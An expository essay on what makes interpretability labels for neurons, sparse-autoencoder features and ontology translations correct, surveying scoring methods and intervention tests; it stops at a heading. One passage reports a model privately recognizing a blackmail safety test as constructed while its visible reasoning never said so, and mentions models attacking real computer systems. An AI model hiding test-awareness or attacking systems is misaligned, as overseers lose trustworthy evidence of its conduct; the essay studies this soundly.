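# What Makes an Interpretation of a Neuron or Feature Correct, and What Makes a Translation Between Ontologies Correct

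## What is claimed when a neuron or feature is given a meaning

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside artificial neural networks, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers design how a network learns, but they don't choose what it learns, and training produces billions of numbers with no guide to what they mean. Much of interpretability consists of assigning meanings to parts of the network, such as saying that a neuron detects dogs or that a feature represents deception. Researchers disagree about what would make such a statement true. The same disagreement arises when someone tries to translate one whole scheme of concepts into another, such as an AI system's scheme into the one people use.

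### Neurons, activations and features

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into a list of numbers. Each layer then computes a new list from the previous one, and the last layer produces the output. A neuron is one position in such a list. The network computes the neuron's value by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in the previous layer and applying a simple function to it, commonly one that replaces negative results with zero. The neuron's value on a given input is its activation. Researchers also use "activation" for the whole list of values at one layer, which is the network's state at that point in the computation.

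Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The standard example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that fires for both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Such neurons contradict the natural first guess that each neuron stands for one thing. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) traces that guess to the "neuron doctrine" of neuroscience, which treats the single nerve cell as the basic unit of the nervous system.

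The usual explanation for why training produces neurons that respond to several concepts is superposition, in which the network encodes many more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts share neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a toy version in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean cat, 1 and 3 mean chair, and 2 and 3 mean bread. Three neurons form only three pairs, but 512 neurons form 130,816. If a cat sits on a chair, all three neurons fire and bread appears to be present too, so the code works only when few concepts occur at once. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and they point to work showing that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough of them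 for each concept to have its own.

If a network represents concepts with combinations of neurons, then a label should describe a combination. We can treat the network's state as a point in a space with one axis for each neuron. "Neurons 1 and 2 together" is then a direction in that space, and the projection of the state onto that direction measures how strongly the combination is present. A feature is a direction that someone proposes as a meaningful part of the state. A "unit" is any part of a network whose activity on a given input is a single number, so the word covers both neurons and features.

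Researchers do not know the directions in advance. Their usual tool for finding them is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that they train on the activations of the first. Its encoder takes a state h and computes a longer list z, often several times as long, in which nearly every entry is zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild h as Dz, a sum of fixed directions (the columns of D), each multiplied by its entry in z. In the standard version, training makes the following quantity as small as possible on average:

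‖h − Dz‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The squared term measures the difference between the rebuilt state and the original. The λ term grows with the active entries, so training favors describing each state with few directions. Each column of D is then treated as a feature, and its entry in z as that feature's activation. Nothing in the formula refers to meaning. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that SAEs with partly random components scored nearly as high as fully trained ones on a measure of interpretability, 0.87 against 0.90.

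The case against single neurons is in dispute again. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, argued in an essay that the field had misread its own evidence. He says the cat-and-car neuron detects pointed shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. In 2023 Cammarata interpreted 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model; he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, a newer model, he puts the share near 90%, counting the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. thezvi's *I Can See Everything* points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Neel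 Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely and that several of his examples still look polysemantic.

Measuring the neuron cannot settle that objection by itself, because both sides can agree on every picture that makes it fire and still disagree over whether the right label is "cat faces and car fronts" or "pointed shapes". Whether things count as "unrelated" in the definition of polysemantic depends on how someone classifies them, and so far the classification has been a human one.

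### How researchers produce labels in bulk

Sharkey and colleagues divide the work of interpreting a network into three steps: break the network into parts, describe what each part does, and test the description. GPT-2 XL alone has 307,200 neurons, too many for a team to read through by hand, so researchers now use other language models for much of the describing and testing. They run a large body of text through the network and collect the passages on which a unit is most active. A language model called the explainer reads those passages and writes a short label for what they have in common. Another, called the scorer, then tests the label, typically by using it alone to predict which new passages will activate the unit. The label's score depends on how accurate those predictions are.

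The explainer usually works from excerpts and activation values, without information about how the rest of the network uses the unit. Yet people read the resulting label, such as "deception", as a statement about the network's inner workings.

### Four claims in one label

Suppose the pipeline returns "this feature represents deception". Someone who asserts this may be claiming any of four things:

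1. Coverage: the feature is active on inputs that involve deception.
2. Selectivity: the feature is active only on such inputs.
3. Use: the network uses the feature in producing its output, in a way that has to do with deception.
4. Content: the feature has deception as its content. It is about deception, as the English word is.

Coverage and selectivity are easy to confuse because a list of striking examples seems to support both. When a concept is rare, however, a feature can have nearly perfect coverage and poor selectivity. Suppose one passage in a thousand involves deception, and the feature fires on 99% of those passages and on 1% of all others. In 100,000 passages, it fires correctly 99 times and wrongly 999 times, so about nine in ten firings have nothing to do with deception. Something similar happened with a celebrated feature that seemed to mean "God" in a small model. Astral Codex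 Ten reports that, on closer inspection, features of this kind fired on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and even on text with no logical connection to the subject.

Coverage failures are less obvious. *DECODE* (2026), a paper on failures in automated labelling, discusses feature absorption, in which a feature appears to track a concept but has arbitrary exceptions, where another feature activates instead. For example, a deception feature might not activate on insurance fraud because a fraud feature activates in its place. Neither feature looks faulty when examined alone. An auditor who sees the deception feature at zero therefore cannot infer that the network has registered no deception. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) make the same point in general terms in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*.

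Whether the network uses a unit is a separate question from either. A unit can track deception perfectly and have no effect on the rest of the network, just as a thermometer tracks a room's temperature without heating it. Lamsiyah and colleagues, who reviewed 138 studies of SAEs, use sentiment as an example. A feature may predict whether a text is positive or negative, changing its value may make the network write more positively, or it may represent the network's own judgement of sentiment. Each of these claims needs its own test. To test whether the network uses a unit, researchers have to intervene by setting the unit to a chosen value while the network runs and seeing what changes.

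Content is the claim people most often have in mind, and the hardest to define. Unlike the others, it allows for mistakes by the network. If the feature fires on an honest message that looks deceptive, that counts against selectivity but not necessarily against content, because the network may have mistaken the message for a deceptive one. But a defender of the label can then dismiss any stray activation as the network's error, unless a theory of content specifies in advance which activations are errors.

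The word "deception" is also ambiguous. It could apply to a passage from a novel about a swindler, a user who is lying to the model, or a model that is about to mislead its user. A safety auditor cares mostly about the last, but an explainer writing a label from a page of excerpts can easily fail to specify which one it covers.

Researchers often assert all four claims on evidence for one or two. In the good case that Barez and colleagues describe, a neuron's activation would be large whenever the current word is "blue" and near zero otherwise, and manipulating the neuron would push the output towards or away from blue things. They conclude that such a neuron corresponds to the concept of blue. This conclusion about content rests on evidence of coverage, selectivity and use, and few labels come with all three. More often, as Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position*, people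 take an automatic label to mean that the feature corresponds to the concept it names, when the evidence shows only that the description predicts when the feature activates on held-out text. A label can therefore be plausible (convincing to a reader) without being faithful (true of the network).

### From one label to a whole ontology

An ontology is the set of things, properties and relations that a person, theory or AI system uses to describe the world. Two ontologies can describe the same thing. For example, one description of the gas in a sealed flask gives its temperature, pressure and volume, while another gives the positions and velocities of its molecules. An ontology translation maps descriptions in one ontology to descriptions in another.

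Physics has a translation for this case. The temperature T of a simple gas translates into the average kinetic energy of a molecule by the rule ½m⟨v²⟩ = (3/2)kT, where m is the mass of a molecule, ⟨v²⟩ is the average of its squared speed, and k is a constant. This rule is more than a convenient pairing because it fits with the rest of the translation. Pressure translates into the force of molecules striking the walls, and mechanics then gives PV = ⅓Nm⟨v²⟩ for N molecules in volume V. Substituting the rule for temperature gives PV = NkT, so the translation preserves the gas law that experimenters had found without reference to molecules.

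A worse translation matches temperature with the speed of the fastest molecule in the flask. Heating the gas tends to raise that speed too, so someone who checked only that term against examples might well accept the match, but no gas law follows from it. The good translation also has limits. Countless arrangements of molecules share the same temperature, so nobody can recover the arrangement from the temperature, and a single molecule has no temperature.

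A label translates one term by pairing a unit with a human word, and a researcher can check the pairing against examples of that word. An ontology translation has to carry over many terms together with the relations between them. The two problems are connected because the meaning of a word in a label involves its relations to other terms. To deceive someone is, roughly, to try to make them believe what one takes to be false. If a feature represents deception, one would therefore expect it to be suitably related to whatever in the network tracks what is true and what the listener believes. If nothing in the network tracks these things, the label "deception" is doubtful, even if it predicts activations well.

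A network's ontology may not match the human one. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. Instead of adding and carrying as people would, it used a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. They also mention image models that identified fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Barez and colleagues allow for such cases by defining a concept as a reusable unit of information that may have no natural description in human terms. Joshi and colleagues compare the interpreter's position to first contact with speakers of an unknown language, where an utterance that seems to mean "cold" might describe the temperature, express the speaker's discomfort or be a metaphor.

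### Why developers need an answer

Developers already judge their models partly by readings of this kind. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic examined it with a method described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). One language model turns an activation (here, the whole list of values) into a paragraph of English, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that paragraph. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding but does not explicitly reward faithful explanations.

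In one test, the model learned that an engineer named Kyle, who was having an affair, planned to shut it down. It declined to blackmail him, citing ethical reasons, and its written reasoning never mentioned that the situation might be a test. But according to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the verbalised activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The method put the rate of such recognition above 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, though in most of them the model almost never mentioned a test in its own text.

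It matters whether the English is right, because if the model took the scenario for a test, its refusal is weaker evidence of what it would do to a real Kyle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe these as cases where Claude "believed, but did not say" that it was under evaluation. That is a claim about content, and if it is also meant to explain the refusal, it is a claim about use as well. They corroborated their case studies with independent methods, which helps. Still, an activation might resemble those that occur on text about tests without having contributed to the decision to refuse.

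Such judgements are becoming more common. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has turned mainly to present-day safety work, including investigations of incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems. He writes that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. He adds that newer models solve more problems without writing their reasoning down, so investigators depend more on what they can read from activations.

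Researchers and philosophers have offered several accounts of what would make such a reading correct. By the standard built into the labelling pipeline, a correct label predicts when the unit is active, including on inputs the explainer never saw. Researchers who want to control models ask that a correct label predict how the output changes when they change the unit's value. Natural language autoencoders suggest a different standard, that a description is correct if someone could rebuild the original state from it alone. For whole ontologies, one proposal is that a correct translation preserves structure, so that relations among terms, such as the gas law, also hold among their counterparts. A more practical proposal is that a translation is correct if it carries over goals and the answers to questions. Some researchers expect certain concepts to translate because the structure of the world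 would lead very different learners to them. On one view from the philosophy of mind, a unit's meaning depends on its function, the job that training shaped it to do in the network.

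## The view that a correct label predicts when the unit is active

On the simplest account of correctness, a label is a prediction of how active a unit will be. Someone who knows only the label "deception" should be able to look at any input and predict the unit's activation on it. The label is correct to the extent that those predictions are right. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) use this idea in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, where they take the goal of a label to be a human-readable approximation of the function from inputs to the unit's activation.

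One attraction of this account is that anyone who can run the network can check a label, and people who disagree can test their rival labels on the same inputs, without a theory of what it takes for a network to represent something. Coverage and selectivity also fall under one standard, since a label that fails at either will make bad predictions. The unit doesn't need a single meaning. "Cat faces and car fronts" is a good label if the neuron fires on exactly those things. If the neuron also fires on pool tables, as Cammarata claims, the label made a wrong prediction, and one that includes pool tables should replace it. A defender of this account would say that two labels that make the same prediction for every possible input differ only in wording.

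Researchers can't check a label's predictions on every possible input, so they have to choose which inputs to test and a formula for scoring the predictions. Several popular choices give high scores to wrong labels.

### Simulation

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, built the pipeline from which most later ones descend. They labelled the neurons of GPT-2 XL, with GPT-4 as both explainer and scorer. For each neuron the procedure went roughly as follows:

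1. Run about 60,000 short excerpts through GPT-2 XL and record the neuron's activation at every token (a word or piece of a word).
2. Give GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations, along with the values, and have it write a short label.
3. Give GPT-4 the label and ten excerpts without the values, and have it guess the activation at each token. This step is the simulation.
4. Compute the correlation between the guesses and the real activations.

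With real activations aᵢ and guesses sᵢ at n tokens, the correlation is

r = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / (σₐσₛ)

where ā and s̄ are the averages and σₐ and σₛ the standard deviations. It equals 1 when the guesses rise and fall in exact proportion to the real values, and it is near 0 when the two have nothing to do with each other. Scale makes no difference, so a scorer that guesses half the true value everywhere loses nothing.

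In an announcement with the same title, OpenAI reported over 1,000 neurons whose labels scored at least 0.8. The vast majority of labels scored poorly, and GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people did.

### Detection and fuzzing

A label can be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. Simulation tends to give the broad label a high score because many of its test excerpts strongly activate the feature. In those excerpts "stop" follows "don't" or "won't", so the broad label predicts the feature's activity well.

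Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, score a label by how well it separates excerpts that activate a feature from excerpts that don't. They argue that this suits SAE features because these are zero almost everywhere, so we know most about a feature's value once we know whether it is active.

In detection, the scorer receives the label and five short excerpts, and answers yes or no for each whole excerpt. In fuzzing, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the scorer judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. For example, if the label is about positions in American football, an excerpt on "Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski" should get a yes in detection. In fuzzing, it should get a yes if "tight end" is marked, but an excerpt about football coaches should get a no if "about" and "men" are marked.

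Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features with the open model Llama 70b costs $588 by detection and $676 by fuzzing, compared with $3,600 to $18,700 by simulation. Their labels had median scores of about 0.75 on both detection and fuzzing, while labels assigned to features at random got 0.51. When people rated 81 labels, their ratings agreed best with the fuzzing scores (a rank correlation of 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

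A label can also score well on one test and poorly on another, often for identifiable reasons. The label "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the scorer could confirm that a marked "is" was such a verb. It scored 0.43 on detection, worse than guessing, because such verbs are common in English and the label doesn't specify which sentences activate the feature. Another label, about web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The scorer could recognize a marked address but couldn't predict which parts of it activated the feature.

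A label's score also depends on which examples the explainer sees. Given only the strongest activations of one feature, the explainer described a buffer, and the label scored 0.74 on detection. Given examples from the feature's whole range, it added colloquial words such as "buff" and the name "Buffy", and the score rose to 0.93. But for a feature about food and leftovers, the label from the strongest examples scored 0.89, while the wider sample produced a vague label about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54. More generally, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in such scores to how researchers set up the pipeline.

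### Separate scores for separate faults

If labels fail in different ways, a single score will hide which way a given label failed. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, propose four scores. One of them, faithfulness, requires changing the unit's value. The other three concern only when the unit is active:

- Clarity: a language model writes new texts that fit the label, and the unit should be more active on them than on random text.
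- Responsiveness: a language model rates natural texts for whether they fit the label, and the unit should be more active on those that do.
- Purity: among the same rated texts, the ones with the strongest activations should all fit the label.

Clarity and responsiveness use the same formula, G = |2P − 1|. If every text that fits the label is paired with every text that doesn't, P is the share of pairs in which the fitting text has the higher activation. If activation has no relation to the label, P is 0.5 and G is 0. If the fitting text has the higher activation in 90% of pairs, G is 0.8. Because of the absolute value, a unit that is reliably less active on its concept also scores high. For purity, one ranks the texts by activation, works down the list, and averages the share of texts so far that fit the label.

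Puri and colleagues describe a feature that responds to the phrase "under someone's belt", as in having experience under one's belt. An explainer had labelled it "belt". The label scored low on clarity because most sentences a language model writes about belts don't activate the feature. It still scored high on responsiveness and purity, because the texts that activated the feature contained the word "belt" and presumably few of the other sampled texts did.

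They also examined labels for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, written by an explainer tuned for high simulation scores. Many labels with high simulation scores had low purity, meaning the neuron also fired strongly on things the label didn't describe. The top tenth of labels by simulation score did only slightly better than the rest on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity.

For SAEs trained on a small Google model, average clarity fell from 0.57 with about 16,000 features to 0.46 with about 65,000. Puri and colleagues suspect that the larger dictionary splits concepts so finely that the explainer can't describe the differences.

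The procedure probably makes the labels look better than they are, because it discards texts rated as only partly expressing the concept, which are the hardest cases for applying a label. In one set of ratings, GPT-4o gave 24,766 texts this middle grade and 19,716 the top grade, so the discarded texts outnumbered the clear examples.

### The pets neuron

All of these scores compare how active the unit is on each input with whether the label fits that input. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng use this shared structure to put 18 scoring formulas into one framework, NeuronEval, and then test the formulas.

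Suppose a neuron fires on pets and nothing else, and we test it on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. It fires on the first three. We consider four labels, treat each as a prediction of when the neuron fires, and compute three scores for it. Recall is the share of activating pictures that fit the label. Precision is the share of pictures fitting the label that activate the neuron. Intersection-over-union (IoU) is the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one.

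| Label | Pictures it fits | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/2 = 1 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| cat | 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1/1 = 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| pet | 3 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 |
| animal | 6 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/6 = 0.5 | 3/6 = 0.5 |

The labels "pet" and "animal" have the same recall, and "pet", "dog" and "cat" have the same precision, so only IoU is highest for the correct label, "pet", alone. Here coverage is precision and selectivity is recall, the reverse of what many readers will expect. For the imagined deception feature that fired on 99% of deceptive passages and 1% of the rest, the label has a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.09.

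The example shows a problem with a common kind of human study, in which raters look at the pictures that activate a neuron most and say whether the label fits them. Such a study measures only recall, so the label "animal" would get a perfect score.

Oikarinen and colleagues test a formula more generally by taking a unit whose correct label is known and deliberately making the label worse. In the missing-labels test, they mark each input that fits the label as not fitting with a probability of one half, which imitates a label that is too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they mark random other inputs as fitting until about twice as many fit as before, which imitates a label that is too broad. Either change should lower the score. A formula passes if the score falls noticeably for more than 90% of units, both in real networks and for idealized units that match their label exactly.

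Five of the 18 formulas pass: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score, and the area under the precision-recall curve. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), so it is high only when both are. Recall fails because it never decreases when the label becomes too broad. Accuracy fails both tests because, when a concept is rare, nearly all inputs neither fit the label nor activate the unit, so errors on the remaining inputs barely change the score.

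A reliable formula must pass, but Oikarinen and colleagues don't claim that passing is sufficient. They also compared the formulas more directly on units with a known meaning, such as the final-layer neurons of an image classifier, each of which stands for one class. They checked which formulas gave the true label a higher score than the false ones. Correlation did best, followed by cosine similarity.

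These results also bear on FADE, because its clarity measure depends on texts that a language model writes to fit the label, and Oikarinen and colleagues found that scores based on generated inputs favor labels that are too narrow. If the pets neuron is labeled "dogs", the model will write texts about dogs, which activate the neuron but don't show that cats activate it too. Purity can detect that error, which is a good reason to report the measures together.

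### Why rare counterexamples go unnoticed

Correlation passes both tests when researchers compute it over inputs sampled uniformly from the data. Bills and colleagues instead scored each label on ten excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) shows how a wrong label can score well. A neuron might fire only on "2000" but be labeled "the years 2000 and 2001". The five top excerpts all contain "2000", so the label is right about them. The error can show up only if at least one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If a fraction p of the corpus does, the chance of that is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, or about 5p when p is small. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of catching the error is 0.5%, and otherwise the label can get a perfect score. Yet if the two years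 are equally common, half of the label's positive predictions are false, and its correlation over the whole corpus would be about 0.71. It would take around 700 random excerpts to have an even chance of including one with "2001".

Oikarinen and colleagues found the same weakness with a larger sample of 25 top inputs and 25 random ones. Making the label apply to twice as many inputs lowered the correlation for only about 60% of real units, compared with more than 99% when they sampled inputs evenly. Oversampling the top activations makes correlation behave much like recall.

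Detection and fuzzing use many more inactive excerpts, but testing on equal numbers of active and inactive excerpts can make a scorer look more precise than it would be on ordinary text. A scorer that marks every active excerpt and 5% of inactive ones as active is right 97.5% of the time on a balanced test. If the feature fires on only one ordinary excerpt in a thousand, the same scorer has a precision of 2% on ordinary text. Paulo and colleagues also recognize that random inactive excerpts seldom contain the feature's most activating word in a different context, so these excerpts can't show whether the feature responds to the word or to the context. They suggest testing with near misses, which are excerpts that activate similar features.

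Huang and colleagues searched for counterexamples to 300 of the GPT-2 XL neuron labels that had scored at least 0.8. They read each label as a claim that the neuron is active on all and only the strings the label describes. To find false positives, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label, put each into a sentence, and checked whether the neuron was active. To find false negatives, they searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the label covered them. They also checked the resulting sentences by hand.

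The labels tested were the best 0.6% of all the labels. On average they had a precision of 0.64, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.56, while labels paired with neurons at random scored zero. About a third of their predictions that a neuron would fire were still false. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.

The correlation between F1 and the original simulation score was −0.1, so among these labels a higher simulation score did not indicate a better label. But all 300 scores lay between 0.8 and 1, so the correlation is little evidence of whether a label scoring 0.9 is better than one scoring 0.2. The strict reading also counts any activation above zero as firing, while simulation gives most weight to strong activations. One could defend the original labels as descriptions of strong activations only, and OpenAI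 did describe labels scoring above 0.8 as accounting for most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior". But then the labels should include that restriction, and people who use them rarely read them that way.

Some of the errors may come from the vagueness of English. More than 30% of the labels in the dataset contain the phrase "related to", and many have the form "years, specifically four-digit years", which leaves it unclear whether other years count. The worked examples in Paulo and colleagues' detection prompt have the same problem. Their football label ends with "specifically the tight end position", yet in the example answers an excerpt that mentions a tackle and a guard counts as a match, while one that mentions a defensive end does not. A label can't be tested until someone settles what it predicts. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal notation, such as a programming language,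 might work better than English, and *Semantic Regexes* (2025) moves toward this by writing labels in a structured language.

### Which inputs should count

Even a perfect score applies only to the inputs tested. On the six pictures above, the labels "dog or cat" and "pet" get the same score. Distinguishing them would require a picture of another kind of pet, such as a goldfish.

Real datasets have the same gaps. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) studied an early language model from Google. The sentences that most activated a neuron could share a clear pattern within one dataset and a quite different pattern within another. Anyone who looked at a single dataset would have been confident in a simple label, even though the neuron encoded something more complicated. The paper attributes the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's internal states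 and partly to each dataset covering only a small part of possible English. The effect also appeared for directions, so moving from neurons to features does not remove it.

The choice of text can even determine whether a feature has any activations to label. When Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text through an SAE with 131,000 features per layer, about 15% of the features never fired. On text closer to the model's training data, 1% never fired.

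So the view has to specify a range of inputs, and it isn't obvious which range is right. Ordinary text is the natural choice if we want to know what a unit usually does. But a safety auditor wants the "deception" label to hold in unusual situations, perhaps ones that aren't in any dataset. OpenAI warned in 2023 that even high-scoring labels might do badly on unfamiliar text because they are "simply describing a correlation".

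Even after we settle on a dataset, scoring a label over all of it with human judges is expensive, because they have to look at every input. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, later retitled *Beyond Top Activations*, put the cost at about $600 for one label on one neuron of an image network. To reduce it, they sampled most heavily from pictures where both the neuron's activation and a rough estimate of whether the label applied were far from average. The estimate came from SigLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. They then weighted the judges' answers to correct for the uneven sampling, so that the result still estimated the correlation over the whole dataset. This took about 30 times fewer pictures than sampling evenly.

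Oikarinen and colleagues also had to correct for human error, because the paid raters in their trial gave the wrong answer 13% of the time. At that rate, if a concept appears in one picture in a thousand, a single rater will produce about 150 false sightings for every true one. They therefore used Bayes' rule to combine answers from several raters. If a concept has a 1% chance of being present at the start, the chance rises to only 6% after one rater says yes, then to 31% after a second yes and 75% after a third. Combining answers this way, instead of averaging them, cut the number of ratings by another factor of five. Together with the earlier reduction, this lowered the total cost from an estimated $108,000 to $720.

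In the full comparison, on two image networks, a method called Linear Explanations produced the best labels. It can describe a neuron as a weighted sum such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", but the human raters judged a version that gives each neuron a single concept. Even those one-concept labels beat the prose labels written by language models. This counts somewhat against the usual practice of having language models write the labels, although the winning version learned its labels from SigLIP, which also guided the sampling.

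### What perfect prediction leaves open

A label could correctly predict a unit's activation on every possible input and still not tell us what the unit does. In OpenAI's own example, a neuron that fires on every period might signal that the next word should start with a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences. The label "periods" would be equally accurate in either case.

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) point out in *Circuit Insights* that an activation value does not show which parts of the input produced it. A feature may be active at one word because of a name several words earlier. An explainer that is given the passage with only the active word highlighted has to guess the cause.

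This view also leaves no room for mistakes by the network. If a deception feature also fires on honest messages that look deceptive, "messages that look deceptive" predicts its activity better than "deception" does, so it counts as the more correct label. We can always widen or narrow a label in this way, and if a label fits perfectly, no input counts as a mistake. An auditor who wants to know whether a model took an honest message for a lie needs a label that the unit can sometimes get wrong. Some people will accept that the view rules out mistakes, and say that it was imprecise to call the network mistaken in the first place.

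A label that predicts a unit's activity may not describe anything the network uses. Huang and colleagues also changed the values of neurons in GPT-2 XL. On most tasks, changing the neurons they chose by label affected the output about as little as changing neurons chosen at random.

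## The view that a correct label predicts what happens when the unit is changed

Someone who says that a feature represents deception is usually making a claim about how the network arrives at its output. If so, we should be able to use the label to predict not only when the feature is active, but also what the network will do differently if we turn the feature up, turn it down, or give it a value from another input. On this view, a label is correct to the extent that the predictions about these changes come true.

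The case for this view is that a unit can carry information that the rest of the network doesn't use. Suppose the activations at one layer predict almost perfectly whether a chatbot will refuse a request. Joshi and colleagues point out that an earlier layer may encode another concept that affects both those activations and the refusal. A label like "about to refuse" would then predict the activations very well, but changing them would not affect what the chatbot does. If the activations and refusals always occur together in text, testing the label on more text won't reveal this, so researchers have to separate them by experiment.

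Interventions can also distinguish between labels that predict the same activity. Suppose we switch on OpenAI's period neuron in the middle of a sentence. The network should produce a capital letter if the neuron signals that one comes next, or miscount the sentences if the neuron helps to count them.

### Encoded and used information

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, distinguish the information a network encodes from the information it uses. A group of neurons encodes a property, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, if someone can recover the property from their activations. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the property from those activations. The network uses the information if modifying those neurons changes its predictions. Antverg and Belinkov add that the change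 should concern only that property, since damaging a network at random will also change its predictions.

Antverg and Belinkov compared three ways of ranking neurons by their importance for grammatical properties, mainly in a multilingual version of BERT. Two of the rankings came from probes, while the third, Probeless, used no classifier. For singular and plural, Probeless ranks neurons by how much their average value differs between singular and plural words. It was not the best ranking when a probe had to recover the property from the chosen neurons, but modifying the neurons it chose had a greater effect on the network's own predictions than modifying those chosen by the other rankings. Antverg and Belinkov concluded that the information a network encodes and the information it uses overlap but are not the same.

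Their results also suggest that whether a network counts as having "encoded" something depends partly on the probe. In some cases, one probe did better with a random or deliberately bad selection of neurons than another did with the neurons it ranked highest. The stronger probe had partly memorized which words go with which answers.

### Ways of changing a unit

Researchers change units in several ways. Ablation removes a unit's contribution, often by setting its value to zero, and shows whether the network's output depended on it. Steering sets the unit to a high value, or adds a multiple of its direction to the network's state, and shows which outputs the unit makes more likely. An interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, replaces the unit's value with the one it has on a different input. Because both inputs are known, researchers can use the label to predict exactly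 what the new output should be.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the interchange intervention with a neuron labelled "years" and the prompt "The year after Y is". It works as follows:

1. Run the network on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's value, z.
2. Run it on "The year after 2023 is", but hold the neuron at z.
3. Compare the output with the label's prediction.

If the network gets the year from this neuron, it should now answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, the neuron doesn't carry the year in a way that matters for this task. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs on which the output matches the prediction. The network has to solve the unmodified task perfectly, because otherwise a wrong answer might only show that it can't count years.

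Huang and colleagues applied this test to GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL, using concepts such as numbers, verbs and locations that covered about 80,000 neurons. They wrote two tasks for each concept, because neurons with the same label may do different jobs. For example, one "numbers" neuron might detect a number while another compares two, so one task asked the model to convert miles to kilometers and the other asked whether one date came before or after another. They then ranked the neurons by how well GPT-4's label for the concept scored, and changed increasing shares of them.

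The neurons with the best-scoring labels affected the output more than random ones only for numbers. A third group, chosen for being most active on the relevant words in the test inputs and least active on other words, had a far larger effect. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this criterion accounted for 80% of the causal effect. But the effect came from hundreds of neurons together, and Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough.

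So the experiment is weaker evidence against the activity view than it first appears. Careful measurement of activity did find neurons that the network uses. GPT-4's labels failed, but they had already predicted activity poorly. A failed task also doesn't refute a label, since the neuron might matter for a task nobody tried. Huang and colleagues accept this, but think that each failure should lower our confidence that the label explains anything about the network's behavior.

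*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) reports a better-known experiment with a more encouraging result. Asked to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a Claude model answered Austin. It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas, or just memorized that Dallas goes with Austin. When the researchers replaced the model's "Texas" feature with a "California" one, the answer changed to Sacramento.

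This is good evidence for the label, which correctly predicted a specific new answer. The prompt still said Dallas, so the model's answer depended on an intermediate step that the intervention could change. But the swap would have given the same result if the features meant "the capital is Austin" and "the capital is Sacramento". Making the same swap in a question about the state's largest city could tell these labels apart. If the features stand for states, the answer should change from Houston to Los Angeles.

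### Labels based on outputs

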